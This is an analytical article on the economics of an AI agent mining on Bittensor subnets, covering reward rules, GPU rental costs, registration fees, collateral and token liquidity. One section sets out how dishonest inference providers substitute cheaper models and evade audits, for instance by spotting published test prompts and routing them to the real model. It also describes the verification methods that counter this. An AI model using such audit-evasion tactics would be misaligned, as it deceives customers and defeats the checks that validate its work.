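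In Manifold's example, $10 is divided among seven machines with asking prices from $2.35 to $2.80. The four cheapest get their full price, $9.70 in total, and the other three get 10 cents each. Under the previous rule, which divided the money equally per machine, each would have received $1.43. Manifold introduced the order book to make pay more predictable, which it did for miners with low costs. An agent that rented an H200 for $2.50 an hour would have to ask for more than that to make a profit, and it could lose nearly all its income to competitors who own their hardware and can ask for less.

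### Checking which model a miner runs

On an inference subnet, a miner can cut its costs by serving a smaller model than the one it advertises. It can also serve a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. If validators cannot detect this, an honest agent has to compete with miners that have lower costs.

Detecting substitution from the text alone is possible but unreliable. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests a simple classifier that looks for patterns of characters. Its score is the chance that it ranks an altered model's output as more suspicious than the original's, where 0.5 is guessing. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the classifier scored 1.00 on a 4-bit version and 0.99 on an 8-bit version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.53 and 0.45, no better than chance.

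*One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers an auditor that can send ordinary chat requests and compare the answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, using at most a few hundred tokens of output. The simplest dishonest provider swaps the model and ignores the audit. A more careful one recognizes published test prompts and sends them to the genuine model. The most sophisticated tries to imitate the genuine model's pattern of answers to any short question. Miners recognizing test prompts is a particular risk on Bittensor because subnet owners publish their scoring code, so validators need tests that look like customers' requests.

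A validator with its own copy of an open model can check more directly. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the validator requests output from the provider at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks its most likely next token, and then replays the request on the trusted copy. Occasional samples can be enough because a wrong model or faulty setup affects many answers. However, the validator must run the model too.

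*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that no software method available to every user could reliably catch a determined cheat. Detection improved greatly when providers disclosed log probabilities, the likelihoods the model assigned to its output tokens. The paper describes trusted hardware as the most robust option, but few providers had adopted it. A subnet is better placed to detect cheating than an ordinary customer, because its owner can refuse to pay miners that don't cooperate.

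Targon uses hardware checks. Manifold's *Targon v6* describes a service that checks a miner's host machine and installs a confidential virtual machine, a sealed environment that hides customers' work from the machine's operator. NVIDIA's software then issues cryptographic evidence that the GPU is genuine, which validators can request. An agent could earn tokens there only if it first found a provider that allows this setup and whose machines support confidential computing.

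### Paying for training work

IOTA, on Subnet 9, trains a single model across many miners' machines. Each miner runs some of the model's layers and passes its activations, the intermediate results, to the next miner. *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, by the subnet's operator Macrocosmos (as of August 2026), says validators check whether these activations are consistent over time, agree with those of other miners on the same layer and have the shape that genuine training produces. Validators also look for repetition and shortcuts that suggest faked work.

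A miner's total score covers roughly the last day. Its pay is proportional to

$$\text{share of the run's score} \times (1 - \text{burned fraction}) \times \text{run's share of the subnet's pay}$$

If a training run controls half the subnet's pay and burns 20 percent of that half, a miner with 5 percent of the run's score would receive 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2 percent of the subnet's pay. Some layers have more work to score than others, so two equally capable miners on different layers can earn different amounts.

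IOTA assigns the work, so an AI agent would not have to decide what to build. It would need a suitable GPU, a stable connection and up-to-date software. Short failures do little harm, because the system restarts a crashed miner and makes it wait at most about five minutes between attempts. Because IOTA uses a one-day scoring window, a newcomer can reach its full share sooner than on Chutes, but also loses it sooner if it stops.

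However, the pay depends heavily on Macrocosmos. A run can remove its lowest-scoring miners after every training round, even if their work is acceptable. Operators can multiply one miner's earnings up or down, remove a miner by hand, or ban all of an owner's machines at once. If the runs' combined shares exceed 100 percent of the subnet's pay, the system burns the entire amount for that period. A miner can also earn nothing because its run has ended, even if all its machines are working.

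### Paying the winner of a contest

On Subnet 62, known as Ridges, miners submit coding agents instead of serving requests. Validators run the agents on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems. An undated contest page from Agentao advertises a prize pool of over $10,000 a day. After the subnet's team checks the top entry for malicious code, the miner who submitted it gets all the pay for that payout period.

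Ridges later added a second benchmark and required a new entry to beat the leader by a margin that shrinks over time, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet 62 Ridges*. The margin makes it harder to win with a trivial change to the leader's open-source code. Subnet 1's data-compression contest similarly required a challenger to score at least 1 percent above the current best, according to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Current Competitions*. Truth Alpha describes a forecasting contest with the same winner-takes-all design, in which validators run the miners' forecasting agents in a closed environment and the network can see the code.

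One advantage of contests for an AI agent is that it could compete for the prize using its own reasoning, which earns nothing directly on a serving subnet. Validators run the entries, so the agent would not need a fleet of machines to serve customers. But it would have to keep improving on the best public program and testing its changes, because rivals can build on every winning entry.

The income would be very uneven. Suppose an agent costs $50 a day to run and has a 1 percent chance each day of winning that day's $10,000 pool. It earns $100 a day on average, twice its costs. But if each day's result is independent, it has a 40 percent chance of winning nothing in 90 days, by which time it has spent $4,500.

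### Does pay track quality?

If stake decides the scores, a miner's pay may depend less on good work than on the approval of a few large validators. Lui and Sun studied this using 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets, from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake and received about 24 percent of the rewards. In more than half the subnets, under 1 percent of wallets together held 51 percent of the stake, enough to control every miner's consensus score.

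Those percentages evidently include wallets that had already left, since the study reports subnets with 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, far more than the number of slots. Most participants were also miners, who don't need stake to do their work. Pay was much more equal among miners than among validators. The average Gini coefficient for rewards, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and 1 when one participant gets everything, was 0.53 among miners and 0.98 among validators.

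Lui and Sun also concluded that miners' pay depended mainly on stake and only weakly on performance. Miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake and 0.10 to 0.30 with performance. But they measured performance by "trust", the fraction of a miner's rank that remains after clipping, which reflects agreement among validators and is a poor measure of quality. In the example above, the agent's trust is 0.20/0.34, or 0.59, and the rival's is 1. If C had agreed with A and B, both miners would have had a trust of 1, even though all three validators thought one was four times as good as the other.

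The correlation with stake is also weak evidence that stake raises miners' pay, because the formula for a miner's incentive share does not include the miner's own stake. A likelier explanation is that miners receive their pay as stake, so those who earn more and keep it end up with more stake. For validators, the formula does multiply influence and pay by stake, so a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 is expected.

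The study's evidence on concentrated voting power is stronger than its evidence on quality, but its data end the day before the dTAO upgrade. Under the current rules, a subnet's own token, alpha, counts in full toward a validator's influence, while TAO counts at only 18 percent, so each subnet's token holders have more say over its miners. It would take new data to establish whether this has spread voting power more widely.

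Lui and Sun proposed capping each wallet's effective stake at the 88th percentile. In their simulations, the cap raised the median coalition needed for a majority from 1 or 2 percent of wallets to about 20 percent. Learn Bittensor's *Announcements and Developments*, last edited in April 2026, lists no such cap. It lists a fee, raised in steps to 18 percent, that favors validators who score miners themselves over those who earn only by lending their stake to another key. Lui and Sun also proposed extra pay for miners with high trust, but this would now need a new measure because the chain no longer computes miners' trust.

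### Validators that copy scores

Copying other validators' scores costs far less than testing miners. Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that copying could also pay better. An honest validator sometimes scores a miner above the consensus and loses pay to clipping. A copier can calculate the stake-weighted median of the public scores and submit it, which closely matches the consensus. Many large copiers earned more per unit of stake this way than honest validators did.

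Copying especially hurts good new miners, because copied scores reflect earlier opinions. In an extreme case, copiers with more than half the stake could keep a new miner's score at zero indefinitely. Their zeros would make its consensus score zero, and they would submit zero again if they copied that consensus.

Bittensor counters score copying with a feature called commit reveal, which hides new scores until they are out of date. According to Learn Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, a validator submits encrypted scores, and the chain decrypts them automatically after one or more tempos. The scores count toward miners' pay only after they are decrypted. A validator that copies can see only older scores, which should differ from the new consensus if miners' performance has changed. The drawback is that an honest miner's first scores and any later improvements take longer to affect its pay.

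Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates that version of the system to December 2024. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports that the staking company TrustedStake claimed in August 2025 that copiers no longer earned meaningfully higher yields. The company was promoting its own policy of avoiding copiers, so its claim needs independent confirmation. Bittensor's documentation is also inconsistent about whether the remedy is on by default. Learn Bittensor's page from August 2026 says commit reveal is off, while Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* says it is on for new subnets. Owners can change the setting in either case, so an evaluator has to check it for the specific subnet.

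Hiding the scores prevents copying only if they change quickly enough, and scoring rules that keep miners' pay steady tend to slow those changes. One default tempo is 0.7 percent of the seven days that Chutes counts, so a score from one tempo ago would usually still be nearly right. On a contest subnet, the same entry may lead for days, and copied scores could be correct until another entry takes the lead. Learn Bittensor acknowledges that if rankings are too static, nothing can stop copying from being profitable. It mainly recommends designing tasks that demand continual improvement, which would also make an agent's income less secure.

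### The owner's power over scoring

A subnet's owner can change a miner's income without judging that miner, because validators usually run the owner's scoring software and a new version can change what counts as good work. Targon's order book is an example. In Manifold's illustration, pay for the three most expensive machines would have fallen from $1.43 to 10 cents for the same service. Keeping up with these changes would add to an agent's reasoning costs, and some changes would force it to replace its hardware.

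Since October 2025, owners have also been able to run two scoring systems on one subnet and divide the pay between them. If an owner moves half the pay to a new task, a miner that does only the old one loses half its income even if its ranking stays the same. A change in the number of systems takes effect immediately, but Learn Bittensor says owners can make one only every 7,200 blocks, or about once a day. Owners can also reduce the number of slots, which removes the lowest-earning participants. Learn Bittensor listed as work in progress a limit on how often owners can change other settings, intended to stop them from excluding validators and taking their pay.

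Owners in turn depend on the people who control the chain. In April 2026, Covenant AI, a major developer of Bittensor subnets, left the network and accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending its subnets' emission and selling tokens to pressure it. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. TAO fell about 18 percent that day, which reduced the dollar value of miners' pay across the network, not only on Covenant AI's subnets.

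## What it costs to enter, stay and sell the tokens

An agent needs money before its first payout. If scores are tallied over seven days, an agent that spends $200 a day and would earn $200 a day at its full score ends its first week about $700 behind, plus the registration fee. If $150 of its daily spending goes to renting machines and the provider requires a month's rent in advance, the agent needs $4,500 for rent at the start.

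Miners pay the registration fee in TAO, so a new agent must buy some or receive it from somebody. Miners used to be able to register by solving a computational puzzle instead. According to Learn Bittensor, the change that introduced the current fee in April 2026 also removed this option.

### The registration fee

Each subnet charges a single fee that moves with demand. According to Bittensor's *Registration burn*, by default the fee halves every 360 blocks (72 minutes), and every successful registration multiplies it by 1.26. It can range from 0.0005 TAO to 100 TAO, or from about 13 cents to $25,000 at $250 per TAO. The subnet's owner can change all four settings. Bittensor's *burn half life* gives the fee after n blocks without a registration as

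$$F(n) = F_0 \times 0.5^{\,n/360}$$

If the fee starts at 1 TAO, three miners who register in quick succession pay 1, 1.26 and 1.59 TAO, and the next would pay 2 TAO. After 72 minutes without another registration, the fee is back to 1 TAO. Increases take effect immediately, even within a block, so the fee can rise before a miner's registration goes through. The miner can set a maximum fee, above which the registration fails.

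The April change also removed the limits on how many miners could register in a given period, so only the rising fee slows a rush of registrations. If the fee starts at 1 TAO, ten registrations in a row cost about 35 TAO in total, or roughly $8,700. On a full subnet, the new registrations would push out ten existing participants.

A high fee lasts only while newcomers keep arriving. From the formula in Bittensor's *burn increase mult*, increases and decay cancel out at one registration every

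$$360 \times \log_2 1.26 \approx 120 \text{ blocks}$$

On a subnet with the default settings, the registration fee holds steady when about 60 miners register a day, or one every 24 minutes. If fewer register, the fee gradually falls to its minimum. With no registrations, it takes about 21 hours to get there from 100 TAO. A fee that stays well above the minimum therefore means that about 60 newcomers a day are paying it. If the subnet is full, they replace nearly a quarter of its 256 participants every day.

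The fee can change so quickly that a published figure for Chutes, Targon or any other inference subnet may be badly out of date within hours. An evaluator has to read the fee and the owner's minimum from the chain at the time of entry.

Bittensor expects the fee to settle near what the marginal newcomer expects a slot to return, which leaves little profit for an agent of average ability. Suppose other miners expect a slot to earn them $300 more than their machines cost. Some of them will register as soon as the fee drops below $300, and an agent that pays the same fee but has higher running costs will lose money. A fee at the minimum is harder to interpret, because it may mean that few miners have the right hardware or that nobody expects to earn anything.

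### Keeping the slot

A subnet has 256 slots by default, which is also the maximum, according to Bittensor's *max allowed uids*. When a subnet is full, a newcomer takes the slot of the lowest unprotected earner. New miners are protected for an immunity period that varies between subnets. Two undated Taostats pages appear to show periods of 7,500 blocks (25 hours) and 12,000 blocks (40 hours), both for subnets that don't sell inference.

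Whether that is long enough depends on how the subnet scores its miners. With a seven-day tally like Chutes's, a miner supplying a constant amount of computing would have only about 15 percent of its eventual score after 25 hours, and could easily be among the lowest earners when its protection ended. With a one-day window like IOTA's, the same miner would already have its full score.

Pay goes to whoever holds the slot when a tempo ends, so a miner that loses its slot at a random moment forfeits about 36 minutes' pay on average. It usually loses more to a new entry fee and the wait for new scores. Owners can remove the lowest earners by cutting the number of slots, but only about once every 30 days.

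### Miner collateral

In July 2026, Bittensor introduced miner collateral, which lets a subnet turn part of the registration fee into a deposit (*The V437 Upgrade*, 2026). Taostats' *Miner collateral* confirms that the feature is live on the main network, but it has no effect on a subnet until the owner switches it on. The two subnets with the 25-hour and 40-hour immunity periods appear to have it set to zero.

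The owner chooses a lock share, p, of up to 95 percent. If the fee is T, the miner permanently loses (1 − p) × T. The rest buys alpha that stays locked in the miner's own account, and the chain releases it only as the miner earns:

$$\text{released each tempo} = \min(\text{locked alpha},\; k \times \text{alpha earned})$$

The owner also sets k, which is 1 by default and can go up to 10. Later changes to either setting don't affect miners that have already registered.

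Bittensor's *Registration collateral* gives the example of a 10 TAO fee with p at 80 percent and k at 1, where the miner loses 2 TAO and locks up 8. At an alpha price of 0.05 TAO, the locked 8 TAO buys about 160 alpha. A miner with an incentive share of 0.5 percent earns 14.8 of a subnet's 2,952 alpha a day, so it would recover the deposit in about 11 days. For subnets that reward trading signals, where a risky strategy can look good for months, the documentation suggests p at 90 percent and k at 0.2. The same miner would then need 61 days to recover its 180 alpha.

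A miner must pay the whole fee at the start, whether or not the subnet locks part of it as collateral. But Taostats points out that a subnet can lock only part of the fee, so it has to charge a large fee if it wants a large deposit. At the maximum fee of 100 TAO, a subnet could lock up to 95 TAO, or $23,750 at $250 per TAO.

For a given fee, collateral helps a miner that stays. The pay it must earn to recover the fee, at a constant alpha price, is

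$$E^{*} = \max\left(\frac{T}{1+k},\; (1-p)\,T\right)$$

In the 10 TAO example, the miner has to earn 5 TAO, because earning 5 TAO also releases 5 TAO of the deposit. Without collateral, the miner would have to earn 10 TAO.

If a miner quits, the rest of its deposit stays locked for as long as the subnet exists. The same happens if validators stop scoring the miner, because it then earns nothing. Bittensor intends this as a penalty for cheating, but an honest agent would suffer the same loss if validators misjudged it, at least until they resumed scoring it. If the subnet closes, the chain converts the locked alpha to TAO and returns it.

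A miner that loses its slot keeps its deposit and can count it toward its next registration. But the deposit is in alpha, so it may no longer be worth enough. In an example from Taostats, a subnet charges a 2 TAO fee and locks 95 percent of it, and a returning miner has 19 alpha locked. If alpha still costs 0.1 TAO, the deposit covers the required 1.9 TAO and the miner pays the remaining 0.1 TAO. If alpha has fallen to 0.05 TAO, the miner pays 1.05 TAO. The registration fails if buying the missing alpha would raise the pool's price by more than 5 percent. In a pool with 100 TAO and equal weights, a purchase of about 2.5 TAO would exceed that limit.

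Validators can also require a deposit for each machine. In Bittensor's example, based on the GPU marketplace Lium, the deposit is 25 alpha per machine, so four machines would tie up 100 alpha, or $1,250 at 0.05 TAO per alpha and $250 per TAO. A miner can set a minimum deposit for the chain to maintain. If the deposit is below that minimum, the miner's earnings go into it first, so an agent could run out of money for its machines while still earning.

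An account's displayed stake includes alpha locked as collateral, so an evaluator who uses that balance to judge whether an agent can pay its bills has to subtract the locked amount.

### What more slots would change

CoinGape reported in late October 2026 that Bittensor had released Null Consensus, an update that expands a subnet's capacity from 256 to 2,500 participants. But Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* still listed the update as upcoming on 11 November. The list describes it as optional, with a shared capacity of 16,000 slots, and gives no figure for a single subnet. If the subnets that opt in share those slots, at most six could have 2,500 each. Estimates should use 256 participants per subnet until Bittensor confirms the release.

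Extra slots would not increase the miners' total pay. If a subnet pays its miners $36,900 a day, the average is $184.50 each for 200 miners and $18.45 for 2,000. The lower amount wouldn't cover even $24 a day for an agent's reasoning.

A good miner's pay would fall less than the average pay per miner, because newcomers reduce its share only to the extent that they add work. On a subnet that pays for computing capacity, pay per GPU would stay the same if there were ten times as many miners but the same total number of GPUs. The weakest miners would be safer, since newcomers could take empty slots instead of displacing them. The registration fee would probably fall, because a slot would be worth less. An agent could keep a slot more easily, but having one would be weaker evidence that it could cover its costs.

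Null Consensus would also change who decides a miner's pay. The phrase "highest-stake-validator miner incentives" in Bittensor's summary suggests that the scores of the validator with the most stake would replace the stake-weighted median. A new miner might get paid sooner because only one validator would need to test it, but that validator could also cut off the miner's income on its own.

### Selling alpha in the pool

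A liquidity pool with equal weights keeps the product of its two reserves constant. If it holds A alpha and R TAO, a sale of x alpha brings in

$$y = \frac{R\,x}{A + x}$$

In a hypothetical pool with 200,000 alpha and 10,000 TAO, one alpha costs 0.05 TAO. One day's pay for all the miners, 2,952 alpha, is worth 147.6 TAO at that price. If the miners sell all of it, they get about 145.5 TAO, and the price falls by about 2.9 percent. At $250 per TAO, their daily income is about $36,400 instead of $36,900, before transaction fees.

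The fraction lost to the falling price is x / (A + x), so it depends on the size of the sale relative to the alpha in the pool. The table compares pools that have the same price but different reserves.

| Pool reserves | TAO received for 2,952 alpha | Loss against the quoted price | Fall in the alpha price | Loss for a miner selling 2% of the day's pay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 alpha, 10,000 TAO | 145.5 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
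| 20,000 alpha, 1,000 TAO | 128.6 | 12.9% | 24.1% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 alpha, 100 TAO | 59.6 | 59.6% | 83.7% | 2.9% |

Even in the smallest of these pools, a miner that sells only its own daily pay loses little on the sale. The bigger problem is that everyone else sells too. If all the miners in the largest pool sold their pay every day for 30 days and nobody bought any alpha, the price would fall 52 percent, from 0.05 to 0.024 TAO. If validators, stakers and the owner also sold theirs, selling one day's full payout of 7,200 alpha would lower the price by 6.8 percent.

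Dividing a sale into smaller ones doesn't reduce the miner's total loss if nobody else trades in between. Waiting helps only if buyers arrive, and the miner's bills may come due first.

The chain's additions and purchases offset these sales, but mostly on a few subnets. On Bittensor's figures from summer 2026, the eight most valuable subnets each received about 237 TAO a day on average, more than the roughly 157 TAO that a full day's miner pay there was worth. The 94 subnets below the emission gate's midpoint received only about 4.8 TAO a day each, while full miner pay at their average price was worth about 16 TAO. If their miners sold everything, traders would have to supply the other 11 TAO or the price would fall.

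These flows don't show how much a pool holds, since traders can add or withdraw far more than the chain does. But they suggest that few subnets can count on a deep pool unless traders keep buying. An evaluator should check the reserves as well as the price, because a high alpha price in a shallow pool may apply only to the first few tokens sold.

Traders who see a miner's sale coming can also profit from it by selling first, letting the miner's sale lower the price further, and then buying the tokens back. Learn Bittensor describes a feature called MEV Shield, implemented by December 2025, that encrypts transactions to prevent this. Small sales are less exposed because they barely move the price.

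### From TAO to a paid bill

If the agent's suppliers don't take TAO, it can exchange its TAO for a stablecoin, a token designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Large exchanges generally ask for identification, so a person might have to open the account. The agent would then depend on that person's continued permission, even if the person never added any money.

A bridge, which makes a token usable on another blockchain, could let an agent sell TAO without such an account. CoinGape reported in October 2026 that a bridge from Forever Money had brought TAO to Robinhood Chain. An agent could perhaps swap TAO for a stablecoin there if enough people traded the pair. It would still need a supplier that accepted the stablecoin, or a service that sold computing credits for it.

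The agent can lose more from the timing of its TAO exchange than from selling alpha. In the 24 hours before CoinGape's report, TAO traded between $244.91 and $255.27, a difference of 4.2 percent. A miner with a 2 percent incentive share would lose only 0.03 percent by selling its daily alpha in the largest pool in the table. Exchanging TAO more often shortens the time the agent holds it, but any fixed withdrawal charge then takes a larger share of each payment.

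An agent that pays its bills may still not control the money. Bittensor accounts can use proxies, which let one wallet perform certain operations for another. A person could keep the main key and let the agent only stake tokens, or could delay its transactions. Payments that look like the agent's own might therefore need a person's approval.

Gamma, a proposal presented at a Bittensor conference in Montreal on 28 and 29 September 2026, could remove some of these steps. It would let subnets spend part of their emission on computing, inference and storage from other Bittensor subnets, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). In mid-November, Bittensor still listed Gamma as upcoming. Under the planned design, burning a subnet's alpha would create dollar-valued service credits, which designated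 spenders could use up to a daily limit.

An agent paying this way would not have to sell alpha in the pool or find an exchange that takes TAO. But the press release describes subnets as the buyers, so a miner might be able to use the credits only if its subnet named it as a spender. The agent would also have to use machines and models supplied through Bittensor. If it used a commercial model from elsewhere for its reasoning, it would still have to sell tokens to pay for that model.

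## Adding up one agent's income and costs

In the earlier example of a well-paid subnet, alpha trades at 0.05 TAO, TAO costs $250, and miners share $36,900 a day. An agent that joins with eight rented GPUs at $2.50 an hour each pays $480 a day for them. It spends another $100 a day on its own reasoning, for a total of $580 a day.

With a 1 percent incentive share, the agent earns $369 and loses $211 a day. With 2 percent, it earns $738 and has $158 left. The break-even share is

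$$s^{*} = \frac{480 + 100}{36{,}900} \approx 1.6\%$$

On a subnet with 200 miners, that is about three times the average share. An agent with a 1.4 percent share would earn $517, which would cover the machines but fall $63 short of its total costs.

### What eight GPUs cost

By late 2026, a rent of $2.50 an hour was a little too low for an H100 and far too low for anything newer. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rent at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. The table below changes only the rent and keeps the $36,900 pool and the $100 for reasoning.

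| GPU | Measure (2026) | Price per hour | Eight GPUs for a day | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Completed rentals, mid-October | $2.74 | $526 | 1.7% |
| H100 | Implied price, 28 November | $2.95 | $566 | 1.8% |
| H100 | Median advertised rate, mid-October | $3.53 | $678 | 2.1% |
| H200 | Implied price, 28 November | $6.88 | $1,321 | 3.9% |
| B200 | Implied price, 28 November | $9.52 | $1,828 | 5.2% |
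| B300 | Liquid Compute index, November | $7.19 | $1,380 | 4.0% |
| B300 | Implied price, 28 November | $10.85 | $2,083 | 5.9% |

The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure gives more weight to high-volume rentals, while the higher one is the median of 36 listed rates. They use different data and dates, so the 79-cent gap isn't exactly a retail markup. But a small agent without a contract is more likely to pay a listed price than a negotiated one, and an extra 79 cents an hour for each of eight GPUs adds up to $152 a day. The agent might pay less on Akash, a decentralized computing marketplace. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), a page on Akash's own site, advertised H100s there at $2.73 an hour.

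The two B300 prices are harder to reconcile. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reported the lower one and explained that new US export rules had left Asian data centers with computing power they could no longer rent to Chinese firms. EconoTimes didn't name the index behind the higher price, so an estimate involving B300s has to allow for both.

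Rents also rose steeply between January and October, by 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In the last full week of November, the H200's rent rose another 14.7 percent. For an agent renting eight H200s by the hour, that increase added $169 to the daily bill, more than the $158 surplus in the opening example.

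A more expensive GPU does more work and so may earn a larger share, but not necessarily enough to justify its rent. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from Ornn, a company that tracks GPU prices, calculated the rental cost of producing a million tokens (fragments of text, not cryptocurrency) with gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Under ordinary load, the cost was $0.29 on an A100, which dates from 2020, $0.47 on a B200, $0.64 on an H100 and $0.98 on an H200. The A100 and H100 figures come from different serving setups, so the ranking is rough. If a subnet pays by GPU type, as Chutes partly does, the profitable GPUs are those that the scoring code overvalues relative to their rent.

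### What the agent's own reasoning costs

The cost of reasoning depends on which model the agent uses and how much it uses it. Qu and colleagues cite a price of one dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, which comes to $24 a day if it runs around the clock. MiniMax M2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Closed models are available only from their developers or the developers' partners, who usually charge per token.

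Ornn compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones and found that the cheapest open-weight model of a given quality completed a task for roughly a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. If that ratio holds for this agent, a closed commercial model would cost it about $120 a day. However, closed models were cheaper at some quality levels, and the best of them scored above every open model in the sample, so an agent that needs the strongest available model has to pay for a closed one.

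That price has been falling. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that the price of text tokens had dropped nearly 60 percent since May (Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips*, 2026). Many tasks also don't need the best model. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, says a fairly cheap model can do a lot of work and the firms using AI most are slowing their spending fastest (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI*, 2026, a Greek account of an Axios report).

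An agent with an open-weight model could also run it on the GPUs that serve its customers. Suppose it writes 20 million tokens a day, which would cost about $13 at Ornn's price of $0.64 per million. An H100 that rents for around $2.60 an hour would have to produce about 4 million tokens an hour to match that price. At that rate, the agent would use 5 of its fleet's 192 daily GPU-hours. If pay is proportional to serving time, an agent that earns $738 a day would lose about $19 a day.

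This works only if the subnet's software permits it and the agent can use a model that is already loaded for customers. Otherwise the agent has to set aside a GPU. Taking one of its eight out of service would cost it an eighth of its income, or $92 a day, so renting a ninth for $71 a day would be cheaper. But if the agent writes only 5 million tokens a day, the ninth GPU would be mostly idle and would cost about $14 per million tokens, over 20 times Ornn's figure. On Targon, where customers rent the GPU itself, the agent has no spare serving time to share.

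Ornn's costs are also on the low side for an agent. They cover only rented computing and count only output, but an agent that rereads its logs and notes at every step takes in far more text than it writes. The model, gpt-oss-120b, is also light, activating just 5.1 billion parameters per token, and a heavier one would take up more of the fleet.

The choice of model also affects what happens when alpha's price falls. An agent that uses part of its own machines' capacity for reasoning earns less alpha, so the dollar cost of that reasoning falls along with its income. If the agent uses a commercial provider instead, its bill stays the same in dollars.

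### The full account

A registration fee of 1 TAO would cost the agent $8 a day if it keeps its slot for 30 days before it has to register again, or $36 a day if it keeps the slot for only a week. If outages and errors also lose it the equivalent of one tempo's pay in every 20, or one a day, its income falls by 5 percent while its costs stay the same. Selling its tokens in the deepest of the pools described earlier takes another 1.5 percent.

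| Per day | Opening assumptions | H100s at $2.95, open-weight model | H100s at $2.95, commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs | $480 | $566 | $566 |
| Agent's reasoning | $100 | $24 | $120 |
| Registration | not counted | $8 | $8 |
| Total cost (from unrounded amounts) | $580 | $599 | $695 |
| Left with a 1% share | −$211 | −$253 | −$349 |
| Left with a 2% share | $158 | $92 | −$4 |
| Break-even share | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

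The cheaper model almost makes up for the more expensive GPUs. But GPU rent is 95 percent of the open-weight agent's costs and 82 percent of the commercial one's, so on a subnet that pays for computing, cheaper rent would help more than a cheaper model. Even if its reasoning were free, this agent would need a share of nearly 1.7 percent.

The result is more sensitive to income. With TAO at $200, the break-even shares rise to 2.2 and 2.5 percent. If a subnet burns half its miners' pay, every share in the bottom row doubles. On a subnet with the average alpha price of summer 2026, miners share about $7,500 a day, and the open-weight agent would need more than 8 percent of that to break even.

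### Competing with cheaper machines

If miners are paid in proportion to capacity, the agent's share depends on how many GPUs the other miners supply. In the late-2026 account, the subnet's miners together receive about $34,500 a day after losses, assuming they all suffer the same losses as the agent. Eight H100s earn 2 percent of that only if the whole subnet has the equivalent of 400 H100s.

When 400 GPUs are mining, each earns $86 a day and costs $71 to rent. Anyone who can rent an H100 and run the software can collect the difference, so miners should add more GPUs. At about 490 GPUs, each earns just enough to cover its rent. Miners who rent at the same price as the agent then have no reason to add more, and the agent has no money left to pay for its own reasoning.

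Rivals with cheaper machines would keep adding more. In August, Ornn's indicative hourly price for a three-year H100 rental was 68 percent of its one-month price. At that ratio, a GPU that rents for $2.95 an hour would cost about $2.01, or $48 a day, on a three-year contract. Miners paying that much could profitably add machines until the subnet had about 715. Each GPU would then earn $48 a day, and the agent would lose $180 a day before paying for any reasoning. The agent could hardly sign a three-year contract to match them, because it has no legal identity or credit history.

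Miners who own their machines can accept even lower earnings. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which costs up to $1.68 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who has already paid for the GPU and can't find another use for it gains by mining whenever the earnings exceed the cost of electricity and hosting.

In a tight rental market, though, owners can usually find another use for their GPUs. A firm that pays $2.01 an hour for an H100 and can sublet it for $2.95 gives up $2.95 by mining, so it should leave the subnet once mining pays less than that. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) described such a market early in the year, when on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. Kress said that customers renewing long rentals of H100-generation GPUs were paying up to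 twice their original rate, so the cheap contracts are also expiring. Competition should then push mining pay down to roughly the market rent, but not to the cost of electricity.

Mining pay equal to the market rent would still cover the agent's machines at most, and the agent would probably fall short by renting at a retail price somewhat above the market rate. The shortage also may not last. The Asian operators in The Business Times' report were looking for buyers for idle GPUs, and owners in that position might accept subnet pay well below the usual rent.

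Some suppliers can earn more than others even in a competitive market. Ornn cites September counts of 18 to 22 companies selling access to the same popular open models through the marketplace OpenRouter, with the most expensive charging 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. Their reliability, capacity and precision vary, so a better-run service can charge more. A well-run miner can likewise earn more per GPU than a careless one. An agent may also save on labor, since $24 a day buys very little of an engineer's time. But other miners can run the same agent software, which would remove its advantage over them.

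Mark Basa, a Bittensor promoter who runs a site that tracks subnets' earnings, says in MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action* that as miners crowd into the most valuable subnets, "competition gets fierce and margins shrink". He adds that smaller subnets tend to have full slots too, because they are cheaper to enter, so an agent that can't compete on a rich subnet can't easily move to a poorer one.

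The rent inference miners pay rose in 2026, while the price of the text they produce fell. Cheaper text doesn't directly cut the alpha they earn, but it reduces what a subnet like Chutes can charge its customers, and so leaves it less revenue for buying back alpha.

### What miners have earned

Published earnings give a partial check on this. School of Crypto's *Analytics for the Top Daily Earning Subnets and Miners in Bittensor* (The TAO Daily, 4 February 2026) covers one day's pay for up to ten of the best-paid miners on each of the top 50 subnets that weren't burning everything. For consistency, the dollar amounts below use $250 per TAO rather than that day's price.

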